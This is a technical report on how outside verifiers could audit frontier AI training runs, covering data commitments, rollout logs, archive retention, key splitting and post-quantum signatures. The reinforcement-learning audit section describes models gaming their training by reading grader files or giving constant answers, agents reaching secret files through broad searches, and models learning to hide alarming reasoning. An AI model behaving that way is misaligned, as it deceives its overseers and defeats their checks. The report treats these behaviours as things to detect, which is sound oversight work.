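Inexact replay also makes the hashes of single steps much less useful. The verifier can't tell from two hashes whether the underlying states are close, so it needs the recorded end state as well as the starting state. With recovery checkpoints every 22 steps, it would have to replay every step from one checkpoint to the next, which raises the cost of 459 checks from $0.44 million to $0.85 million.

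That increase is small compared with the likely cost of exact replay. Deterministic training would add $0.7 million to $3.4 million to the cost of the reference run at the slowdowns Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. Xia and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 13% to 50% when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on different GPUs, nearly all of it from determinism. An operator that doesn't already train deterministically might therefore spend more on making the run repeatable than on all the drives and replays for challenges within a day.

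## Whether data and batch order can be committed in advance

Replaying a step shows that the recorded batch leads from one state to the next, but not that the operator chose that batch before seeing how the run was going. If the training text already exists when the run begins, the operator can commit to all of it then, along with the order in which it will be used.

### One root for the whole dataset

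Operators usually join their documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the reference run's 50 trillion tokens make about 6.1 billion sequences.

With one Merkle leaf per sequence, the leaf hashes take 195 GB. The full tree takes 390 GB, or about $7 of drive space. A single processor core could hash the 200 TB of text with SHA-256 in about 37 hours. To prove that one sequence belongs to the dataset, the operator supplies 33 hashes, or about 1 KB.

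The root fixes the data but not the order in which the run uses it. To fix the order, the operator commits to a random seed, a short number from which a known program computes the whole shuffle. The seed is only a few bytes long, but it determines all 500,000 batches of 12,207 sequences each.

A dishonest operator who knows a fixed seed while arranging the files could still control when the model reads particular text. The data loader for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, shuffles with the seed 42. For a controlled experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes computing that shuffle in advance and arranging the files so that the loader would read chosen text at chosen positions.

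Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training texts, and ∘ joins values end to end. The operator picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, to allow several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character, or swapping two texts, produces a different seed and an unrelated order. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes alone. The last texts in the order become the held-out set for the overfitting test, so the operator can't choose them.

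Without such a rule, an operator that knows the current weights could craft or reorder a batch so that the update moves the model in a direction the operator chooses. It could then claim to have trained the model on a harmless dataset when it had really used other data.

The operator can still try many values of s_rand and keep the order it likes best. Three chosen sequences all land in a particular 1,000-step segment once in 125 million shuffles on average, and a 32-bit s_rand allows 4.3 billion tries. The verifier could prevent this by supplying s_rand after the operator publishes the root.

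Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine the data with everything else that defines the start of a run:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ root(data) ∥ root(w₀) )

The symbol ∥ also joins values end to end, and w₀ stands for the starting weights. The private specification includes the model's architecture, the batch size and the shuffling seed. The operator picks that seed, so the file-arranging trick would work here too unless the seed came from the data or the verifier.

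After the operator publishes the commitment h, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The operator runs a first training step on the sequences at those positions and proves that it followed the specification. It can't prepare this step beforehand, so the proof ties the commitment to a real computation. The commitment can also cover promises, such as a maximum number of operations or the hash of a content filter. Each later proof includes a running total of operations and fails if it exceeds the promised maximum.

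### What open runs show

Developers of open models already publish most of this information. Ettinger and colleagues released the training tokens for Olmo 3's base models, along with the intermediate checkpoints, code and logs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model whose developers released checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning.

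*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) includes the data order in its release. The team trained models with 150 million to 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A function computes each position in the order from a seed, so nobody has to store the shuffle. If a batch holds B sequences, step t reads positions tB to (t+1)B − 1, and a tool lists the source documents for any step. The team traced 170 sequences from eight points in training back to their source documents, and in every case the tokens exactly matched those read in training.

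They also released 386 full training states, but these don't include the state of the random-number generator. The models learn by removing random noise from text, so a run resumed from a saved state draws different noise and can't reproduce the original steps.

Engineers at Google repeated the main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on different chips and software. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that their run followed the published loss curve over 5.93 trillion tokens and 1.41 million steps. The runs matched in quality but were not bit-for-bit identical. Restarts within their own system were more exact. After a machine failed in the next stage, the resumed run repeated 127 steps with no difference in the logged loss.

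Their experience also shows how an honest operator could break a commitment by accident. A bug in their data loader made the new run appear to beat the original, but the model had only memorised text. They found the bug through tests on held-out text. Hashing each batch as the chips receive it would probably have exposed it sooner, since the hashes wouldn't have matched the order computed from the seed.

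In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), a neutral platform does the hashing, runs the training and signs a list of the datasets, settings and results. The prototype accepts only pre-approved workflows for small classification and regression models. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept a ban on running its own code.

These projects show that fixing and tracing the order of trillions of tokens is practical. The largest, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of main training, is still much smaller than the reference run. A closed developer could use the same methods while publishing only the root and the commitment to the seed.

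### Checking what the dataset contains

A verifier who has the root and the seed can choose a step, compute which 12,207 sequences it should have used, and ask for them. Proving each sequence separately adds about 13 MB to the batch's 400 MB. Replaying the step then confirms that the run used those sequences. In *OVIG*, checkers reconstruct the full batch schedule before training starts, so they can detect any later departure from it as soon as the operator reveals a batch.

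The leaves can also include information about each text. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf covers an example, its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing. The design also limits how many examples the operator may draw from each category in one pass through the data, and the operator proves that it kept to these limits without revealing which examples it used. The operator writes the labels, though, so the verifier has to compare a sample of them with the text.

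To check a claim about the dataset's content, the verifier runs a filter on randomly chosen sequences. If the filter flags none of 3,000, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.1% of the dataset, though that could still be nearly 6 million sequences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead calculate the guarantee with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error. Their method would need about 1.5 million sequences to reach the same 0.1% margin, so the simpler test suits claims that a kind of material is completely absent.

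Filtering the whole dataset may be cheap enough to make sampling unnecessary. A classifier with 1 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10²³ operations in total. At the reference run's prices, this costs about $140,000, or 0.33% of the cost of training. A trusted cluster of 400 chips could finish in about a week. The result depends on the classifier's accuracy, and an operator that knows the classifier can reword forbidden text until it passes.

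### Why absence is harder to prove

An operator can prove that one exact sequence is missing by sorting the leaves by hash and showing the two neighbours between which the missing hash would fall. The proof is about 2 KB, but it is almost no evidence that the content is missing, because changing one word gives the sequence a completely different hash.

Ordinary data cleaning has the same effect. Oba and colleagues used a dataset in which repeated passages are marked for removal, and chose not to remove them. These passages make up 1.63% of the text but appear in 14.3% of the documents, so removing them would change the hash of each of those documents. It would also shift the text that follows, so that later sequences would start and end in different places and have different hashes too.

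With the rolling hashes in Training Witnesses, a verifier can find an exact passage wherever it starts, but not a paraphrase or translation. To find those, the verifier has to search the text itself, probably inside a trusted cluster, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a match. Even a perfect search covers only the committed dataset, so the verifier still needs replay to detect undeclared additions.

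### Data chosen or written during the run

Real runs rarely follow one plan from start to finish. Ettinger and colleagues lengthened the learning-rate schedule of their 7-billion-parameter model partway through training and cut short the schedule of their larger model. They also trained two copies of the larger model in parallel during its middle stage, then merged them. A chain of segments can't represent a merge, so the record needs an entry that names both parent models and the rule for combining them. The verifier can check the merge by repeating the calculation on the two saved models.

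If the data change during training, the operator can commit to each new portion before using it. Choi and colleagues compute a fresh seed for each portion and continue training in the order that seed sets. This works if each portion has too many possible orders for the operator to search through. Even one day of the reference run uses about 142 million sequences, which is large enough.

Committing to the data in portions is less credible than committing to all of it in advance, because the operator knows the current weights and test scores when it picks each new portion and can choose data to suit them. The verifier also cannot approve the contents of the whole run at the outset, so it has to repeat the filter for every portion. If the verifier objects to the last portion, the operator will already have done most of the training.

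Restarts create a smaller version of this problem. An operator that rolls back an unstable run may want to skip the batches that preceded the instability. It can log the skipped positions and leave the rest of the order unchanged, but it chooses each skip knowing the weights. Changing the batch size also moves every later batch boundary, so the operator should commit to the schedule of batch sizes in advance or log each change. Changing the number of chips need not affect which data each step uses. In OLMo 2, each step reads the same positions for any number of GPUs.

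Text that another model writes before training can go into the tree like any other text. If the verifier also wants to know where that text came from, the operator has to record the model, prompts, settings and seeds used to generate it.

### Recording reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, much of the training data can't exist in advance because it is the model's own attempts at tasks, called rollouts. Choi and colleagues say their seed method doesn't apply here. The operator can still commit beforehand to the tasks, software environments, scoring rules, sampling settings and a rule for generating seeds. Some methods also compare the model with a frozen earlier version to keep it from drifting too far, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would include that version in the commitment.

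The operator then needs to commit to the rollouts at each step, before applying the update. This prevents later editing, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the rollouts, because the operator could insert text of its own. To check, the verifier runs the recorded tokens through the right version of the model and tests whether the committed seed would have selected each one. It can do this for the whole rollout at once instead of generating one token at a time. Leaving aside the extra computation for attention over long texts, checking a rollout of 262,144 tokens would take the reference model a little over two chip-minutes, or about 7 cents. Small rounding differences between generating and checking could still change a token, so the test needs either matching arithmetic or some tolerance.

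Regenerating all the rollouts is a poor substitute for storing them. *PEARL* (2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for updates. Results from outside tools may also change when a rollout is repeated. *PEARL* describes systems that keep generating rollouts with slightly old weights while training continues, so each record must include the version of the weights that produced the rollout.

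Saving only the text loses information, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by passing tokens directly between the rollout system and the trainer. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a store that keeps the token IDs, the probability the model gave each token, which tokens count towards the loss, and which experts processed each token. It also saves history shared between model calls only once. In a session of 50 calls that each resend everything so far and add a similar amount of new text, saving every call in full would take about 25 times as much space.

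### How large the rollout logs are

Token numbers, probabilities and labels take about 10 bytes per token. In a model laid out like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 61 layers and six experts per token in each, expert choices add about 730 bytes per token at 2 bytes per choice.

Published reinforcement-learning runs vary widely in size. *ToolAnchor* (2026) lists 3,000 rounds of 512 rollouts, with responses of up to 10,000 tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) allows up to 90,000 tokens on 256 or 512 GPUs, and *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) allows up to 262,144 for a 1-trillion-parameter model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives the best public figure for the number of rollouts. It describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments.

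| Example | Tokens, at most | Without expert choices | With expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolAnchor*'s settings | 15 billion | 0.15 TB | 11 TB |
| 100,000 sessions a day for 30 days, 262,144 tokens each | 790 billion | 8 TB | 580 TB |
| As much computation as the reference run | 38 trillion | 380 TB | 28 PB |

The last row assumes eight operations per active weight for each token, two to generate it and six to train on it. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training does, so a real run of that cost would produce fewer tokens.

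Storing 380 TB costs about $19,000, including redundancy and servers, and storing 28 PB costs about $1.4 million, or 3.3% of the cost of the computation. An operator with exact replays could recompute the expert choices instead of storing them. Rewards and seeds add only a few dozen bytes per rollout. The tokens already include any tool output the model read, but storing complete files, screenshots or copies of the environment could add much more data.

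### What assessors want to see

Developers have their own reasons to keep these logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises saving every rollout in full, with each component of its reward, because cheating raises a model's score and developers can't tell from the score alone how the model earned it. They can also use old logs to answer questions that nobody thought of during the run.

The audits in *Avalon-M1* depended on such detail. The auditors searched for attempts to read the grader's files and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer earned points. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the graded work from its editing history to see what it did.

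Even a full list of commands can be misleading. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes agents that opened a file of secrets with a broad search that never named it. Its environments therefore record what happened on the machine, sign the record and calculate the reward from it, so that anyone with the record can recompute the reward. Each rollout requires three extra containers (isolated software environments), and each action requires a message to the signing program and a hash of the working files.

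Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine the example answers used in fine-tuning, the environments and reward models, and the rollouts with their metadata. Tests of a checkpoint can show that a model sometimes games its training, but assessors need the rollouts to tell whether real training rewarded it for doing so. To interpret the rollouts, they also need the training objective, settings such as the number of rollouts per task, and the rule for discarding bad rollouts. Assessors could not check what was discarded from a log that contains only the rollouts used for updates, so the operator should commit to the discarded ones too.

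Apollo Research also asks for a record of decisions, including what the developer noticed during the run and what it changed in response. If a developer keeps adding nicer-looking examples whenever it sees alarming reasoning, it may teach the model to hide such reasoning. A hash of the data would not show why the developer added those examples.

Much of this material is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Assessors could work on the developer's machines with a limit on how much data leaves, or send grading instructions and receive only scores. If the developer committed to the data during the run, assessors could check that the slice they received was the original.

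### Deleting committed data

A court or a privacy law may require an operator to delete a document after training. Berghoff's tree stores only hashes of the data, so the operator can erase the text and keep the leaf. The root and the proofs for every other sequence remain valid.

If each leaf includes a secret random number to prevent guessing, an operator deleting a document must destroy its number along with its text. The numbers must be independent, because an operator that derived them all from one key could recreate a destroyed number. Storing them takes about 98 GB at 16 bytes each.

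Deletion disrupts replay more. If the operator must delete 10,000 documents scattered through the reference run, about 2% of the steps lose part of their batch, and a verifier can no longer repeat those steps exactly. Nearly every 1,000-step segment contains at least one such step, so almost none can be repeated in full. Even with 80-step segments, about 80% are affected.

For a few documents, the operator could first rebuild and save the state just after each affected step, so that later replays can skip that step. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, this costs about $42,000 in computation and $1,400 in storage per affected step, which is too much for thousands of documents. Keeping a sealed copy for the verifier would be cheaper, where the law allows it.

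A dishonest operator could also use a deletion order as an excuse to destroy evidence. The verifier should therefore receive the positions of the affected leaves and the legal basis for each deletion, and have a chance to inspect the text or replay the steps before the operator erases anything. If the law requires deletion before the verifier can do either, the verifier should count those steps as unverified.

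## How long the record is kept and who guards it

Saving the reference run's 500 checkpoints costs about $8,000 in chip time, because the chips sit idle during each save. Keeping the checkpoints costs money for as long as the verifier might still ask for one, which is why Shavit counts storage among the running costs of his scheme. This cost is small if inspectors finish within a month, but if a treaty lets them reopen a run five years later, storage and guards cost far more than saving the checkpoints did.

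### Prices for a month and for five years

The cloud prices below are illustrative and come from Amazon's US price list for 2025. The last row assumes the operator buys its own drives and servers for $700,000 and spends about $90,000 on electricity and replacement drives over five years.

| Where the 14 PB sits | Per month | Five years | Share of the $42 million run | Retrieving one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
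| Standard cloud storage | $294,000 | $17.6 million | 42% | No charge, at once |
| Instant archive | $56,000 | $3.4 million | 8% | $840, at once |
| Ordinary archive | $50,000 | $3.0 million | 7% | $280 in 3–5 hours, or free in 5–12 |
| Deep archive | $14,000 | $0.8 million | 2% | $560 within 12 hours, or $70 within 48 |
| Operator's own drives | $13,000 | $0.8 million | 2% | No charge, at once |

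Amazon also charges for data that leaves its cloud. Taking out one checkpoint would cost about $2,400, and taking out the whole archive would cost about $700,000, nearly as much as storing it in the deep archive for five years. An operator that expects challenges is therefore better off keeping the record on its own drives.

These figures don't include guards. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, who cost $400,000 a year at $80,000 each. Over five years that comes to $2 million, more than twice the cost of the drives and power. But the 700 drives fit in about one rack, so the same guards could protect the archives of dozens of runs.

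The operator could also save money by deleting most checkpoints after a year. If it kept all 500 for the first year and then only one per day of training, five years of standard cloud storage would cost $4.7 million instead of $17.6 million. But a question raised in the third year might then require replaying a whole day of training, at nearly $1 million, instead of one segment at $84,000.

Baker and colleagues discuss similar savings for sensitive data, such as customers' prompts. The operator might keep the data for only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy, or keep only a sample. They prefer that the verifier choose the sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the data. Under a fixed rule, such as keeping every item whose hash falls in a certain range, the operator could make tiny changes to an item until its hash fell outside the range.

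### What a thief could take

A thief needs only the BF16 weights to run the model. These take up 4 TB of a 28 TB checkpoint and would pass through a 10-gigabit connection in under an hour. An archive holds dozens of checkpoints worth stealing instead of one, because each of the last 50 has had at least 90% of the training, and the second-to-last is missing only 0.2%.

The other files are also useful to a thief. The optimizer values let a thief continue the training, and a series of checkpoints with the data and settings reveals how the operator built the model. Checkpoints from the main run may also be more dangerous than the released product, because they predate the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Shavit notes that a thief can copy stolen weights without being detected.

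The operator has to guard its final model anyway, so a single archive in the same building adds little risk. The risk grows with each backup site, courier and technician who has access. Storing the archive on tape can reduce the risk, because an intruder on the network can't read a cartridge on a shelf. An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB and a drive writes 400 MB/s, so ten drives could keep up with a checkpoint every two hours. The archive would fill about 780 cartridges.

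### Who holds what

In most proposals, the verifier holds the hashes and the operator holds the data. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator keep all the data that their taps hash for as long as the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive data and keeping it in a physically secure data centre, in the owner's country if necessary. The two sides bring the hashes and the data together only in a sealed facility, such as Shavit's trusted cluster.

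The operator fears that the verifier will smuggle the weights out of such a facility, and the verifier fears that the operator will rig the machines to report a match. Both therefore need to inspect the hardware and guard the building together. Files can go in freely, but only a short report should come out, over a line that both sides can read.

Limiting the output matters because people can hide data in almost any large flow. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second through tiny choices in its text, even if a verifier checked the answers by replaying them. At that rate, someone could steal a 1 TB model in under three days. If a sealed facility releases only a one-kilobyte report per challenge, 459 challenges release less than half a megabyte, and smuggling out 4 TB would take four billion reports.

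The operator should publish a Merkle root for the encrypted archive as well as one for the original states, so that the verifier can check from outside the facility that the archive still exists. If 1% of the archive is missing, the verifier has a 99% chance of detecting the loss by requesting 459 randomly chosen encrypted blocks of 1 MB each. The blocks are unreadable without the key, so sending them doesn't reveal their contents. The operator and verifier still have to open a checkpoint in the facility to check whether the blocks decrypt to the state the operator committed to.

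### Splitting and destroying keys

A 32-byte key can encrypt a whole checkpoint, so whoever holds that key and the drives has the model. The usual protection is to split the key *K* into shares. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the operator picks a random number *a* and a large prime *p*, and computes

f(x) = K + ax mod p

It distributes three shares, f(1), f(2) and f(3), and erases *K* and *a*. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, K = 2f(1) − f(2) mod p. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that share equally well.

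Suppose the operator, the verifier and a neutral third party each hold one share of the key. The operator can't make the archive unreadable by deliberately losing its share, because the other two can still recover the key. If those two conspired to read the model, they would also need the encrypted drives, which stay with the operator. The scheme protects against later thieves but not against a dishonest operator, because the operator's machines had the whole key during encryption and could have kept it.

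Keys also make deletion practical. When the retention period ends, the holders destroy their shares of the key, and every copy of the checkpoint becomes unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. The operator needs an independent key for each checkpoint so that it can delete one checkpoint without losing the others. The keys for 500 checkpoints take up 16 KB. The drives are still worth wiping, because nobody can prove that every copy of a key is gone.

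### A log that can only grow

A verifier also needs to know what happened to the archive over the years, including who opened a checkpoint, which drives failed, and when someone destroyed a key. The operator can record these events in an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. After each addition, the operator signs the tree's new root and sends it to the verifier. A short list of hashes then proves that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Web browsers use public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates.

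An operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each party. The parties can catch this by comparing the roots they received. Even with an entry for every training step, the log would take up only about 100 MB at 200 bytes per entry, so each party can keep a full copy.

### Moving the record to the facility

A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries at most 12.5 GB/s. At that speed, one 28 TB checkpoint takes about 37 minutes to transfer, the 200 TB of text takes less than four and a half hours, and the 14 PB archive takes about 13 days.

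Sending the full states for 459 challenges would take 12 days over the link, well within a 43-day run. It would take four months over a 10-gigabit link. The operator of a distant data centre might therefore prefer to have the facility on its own campus, connected by a short private fibre.

Moving the whole archive by van can be faster than sending it over fibre. The 700 drives weigh about half a tonne, and servers at the other end could read them in parallel in about 29 hours. Moving the drives physically also means the facility needs no outside data link. But a checkpoint spread over ten drives takes about three hours to read, so fibre is faster for single challenges on the same campus.

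### Lost and withheld records

An operator that refuses to produce a record gives the verifier reason to be suspicious. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusal is itself a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state has broken the rules. They suggest making refusal itself a procedural violation. In 1993, after North Korea refused access to two sites, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

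Accidental loss is harder to judge, but disk failure is an unlikely explanation. If each checkpoint is split into fourteen pieces on separate drives, any ten pieces are enough to rebuild it. Losing the checkpoint would require five of those drives to fail before anyone replaced the first. If 1.5% of drives fail each year and repairs take a week, independent failures will practically never destroy a checkpoint. Fires, software bugs and lost keys are more plausible causes, and they leave traces that an investigator can examine.

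If training was deterministic and the data survive, the operator can also rebuild a lost checkpoint by replaying the training segment before it, which costs $84,000. A verifier can reasonably demand that the operator do this and pay for it.

If part of the record is still missing, the verifier needs a verdict between "compliant" and "in violation". Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the board can report that the agency is unable to verify that no material was diverted, without having to prove that any was. Under a cap on compute, a verifier could treat the missing part as unexplained chip time. Five missing segments of the reference run would leave about 3×10²³ operations, or 1% of the run, unaccounted for. A developer could secretly do a lot of fine-tuning with that much compute, but could not train a second frontier model.

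### How long other fields keep records

Several laws already require companies or states to keep evidence for an inspector:

| Rule | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' ledgers and trading records | 6 years |
| Same rule | Brokers' business communications, among other records | 3 years |
| SEC, Rule 613 | Central audit trail of orders and trades in US stocks and options | At least 5 years, searchable |
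| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation for high-risk AI systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Logs that high-risk systems generate automatically | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Documentation of general-purpose models, held by a foreign developer's EU representative | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| IAEA standard safeguards agreement | Accounting and operating records for nuclear material | At least 5 years |

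Five years is therefore an ordinary period for keeping a record that an inspector may need. The broker-dealer rule requires firms to keep records easily accessible only for the first two years, so they can move older records to slower storage. A similar rule for training would let an operator move older checkpoints from drives to tape.

Rule 17a-4 once required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead keep an audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it. An append-only log offers the same protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite US and European trading rules to show that regulators already rely on network taps when the integrity of evidence is in dispute.

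None of these rules, however, requires anyone to store near-copies of a valuable product. The EU's ten-year duties cover documents that describe how a developer trained a model, not the model's checkpoints. Nuclear inspectors count and seal the material itself, but that material can't be copied. Auditors need old training records, but storing a training archive raises security problems like those of storing weapons, which is a reason to keep it for less time than the paperwork.

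### Cryptography that has to last

A signature on a Merkle root shows outsiders who published it. If somebody learns to forge the operator's signatures in 2030, a root signed in 2026 proves much less. The operator could disown the true root as a forgery, or produce a false one with an old date. A verifier that has kept the original root since 2026 would not be fooled, but it would struggle to convince a court or another government.

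This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and said the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

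Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to list their public-key algorithms, which include ordinary digital signatures. This suggests that the weakness is in signatures and key exchange rather than in hash functions such as SHA-256, but neither company has confirmed it. A broken hash function would be worse, because the operator could then replace the data behind a root. Committing with both SHA-256 and SHA-3 guards against this, and takes one core in each host about 32 seconds per checkpoint.

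Otto reports that an earlier US executive order had already given federal agencies until 2030 instead of 2035 to complete the switch. A record signed in December 2026 and kept for five years would outlast that deadline, so signing it with an older scheme alone makes little sense.

The newer schemes may also have weaknesses. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that against the current standards the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level an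 application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that let users replace a scheme quickly. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature design, which no production system used.

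A training record can afford to be cautious because it needs few signatures. SLH-DSA, another US standard, relies only on hash functions, which the Merkle trees need anyway. Its signatures are large:

| Signature scheme | Size of one signature | One signature per step, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a common older scheme | 64 bytes | 32 MB |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 4.6 KB | 2.3 GB |
| SLH-DSA, highest level, compact version | 30 KB | 15 GB |

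If every step were signed with both post-quantum schemes, a forger would have to break both. The signatures would take up about 17 GB, less than a thousandth of the size of one checkpoint.

The operator can also renew old signatures by signing the log's latest root with a newer scheme while the original scheme is still secure. That single signature covers every earlier entry. Renewal after the original scheme is broken is worthless, because by then the old entries could be forgeries. Publishing the roots widely gives evidence that doesn't depend on signatures. Since 1995, the timestamping company Surety has printed hashes in the *New York Times* for this purpose, and a group of governments could each keep a copy of the 32-byte root.

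DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some hardware bought today may be impossible to secure later. A network card that signs traffic hashes with a built-in key is at risk, so a verifier should check before installation that the card can switch to a new signature scheme.

The operator can't renew encryption in the same way, because re-encrypting an archive doesn't protect a copy that someone has already stolen. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, presumably to read them once they can. The checkpoints are fairly safe if the operator encrypts them with AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data. Anthropic's July attack on AES worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Any public-key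 method that protects the AES keys or the network link is the weak point, so the operator should use post-quantum methods there too, or carry the key shares by hand.
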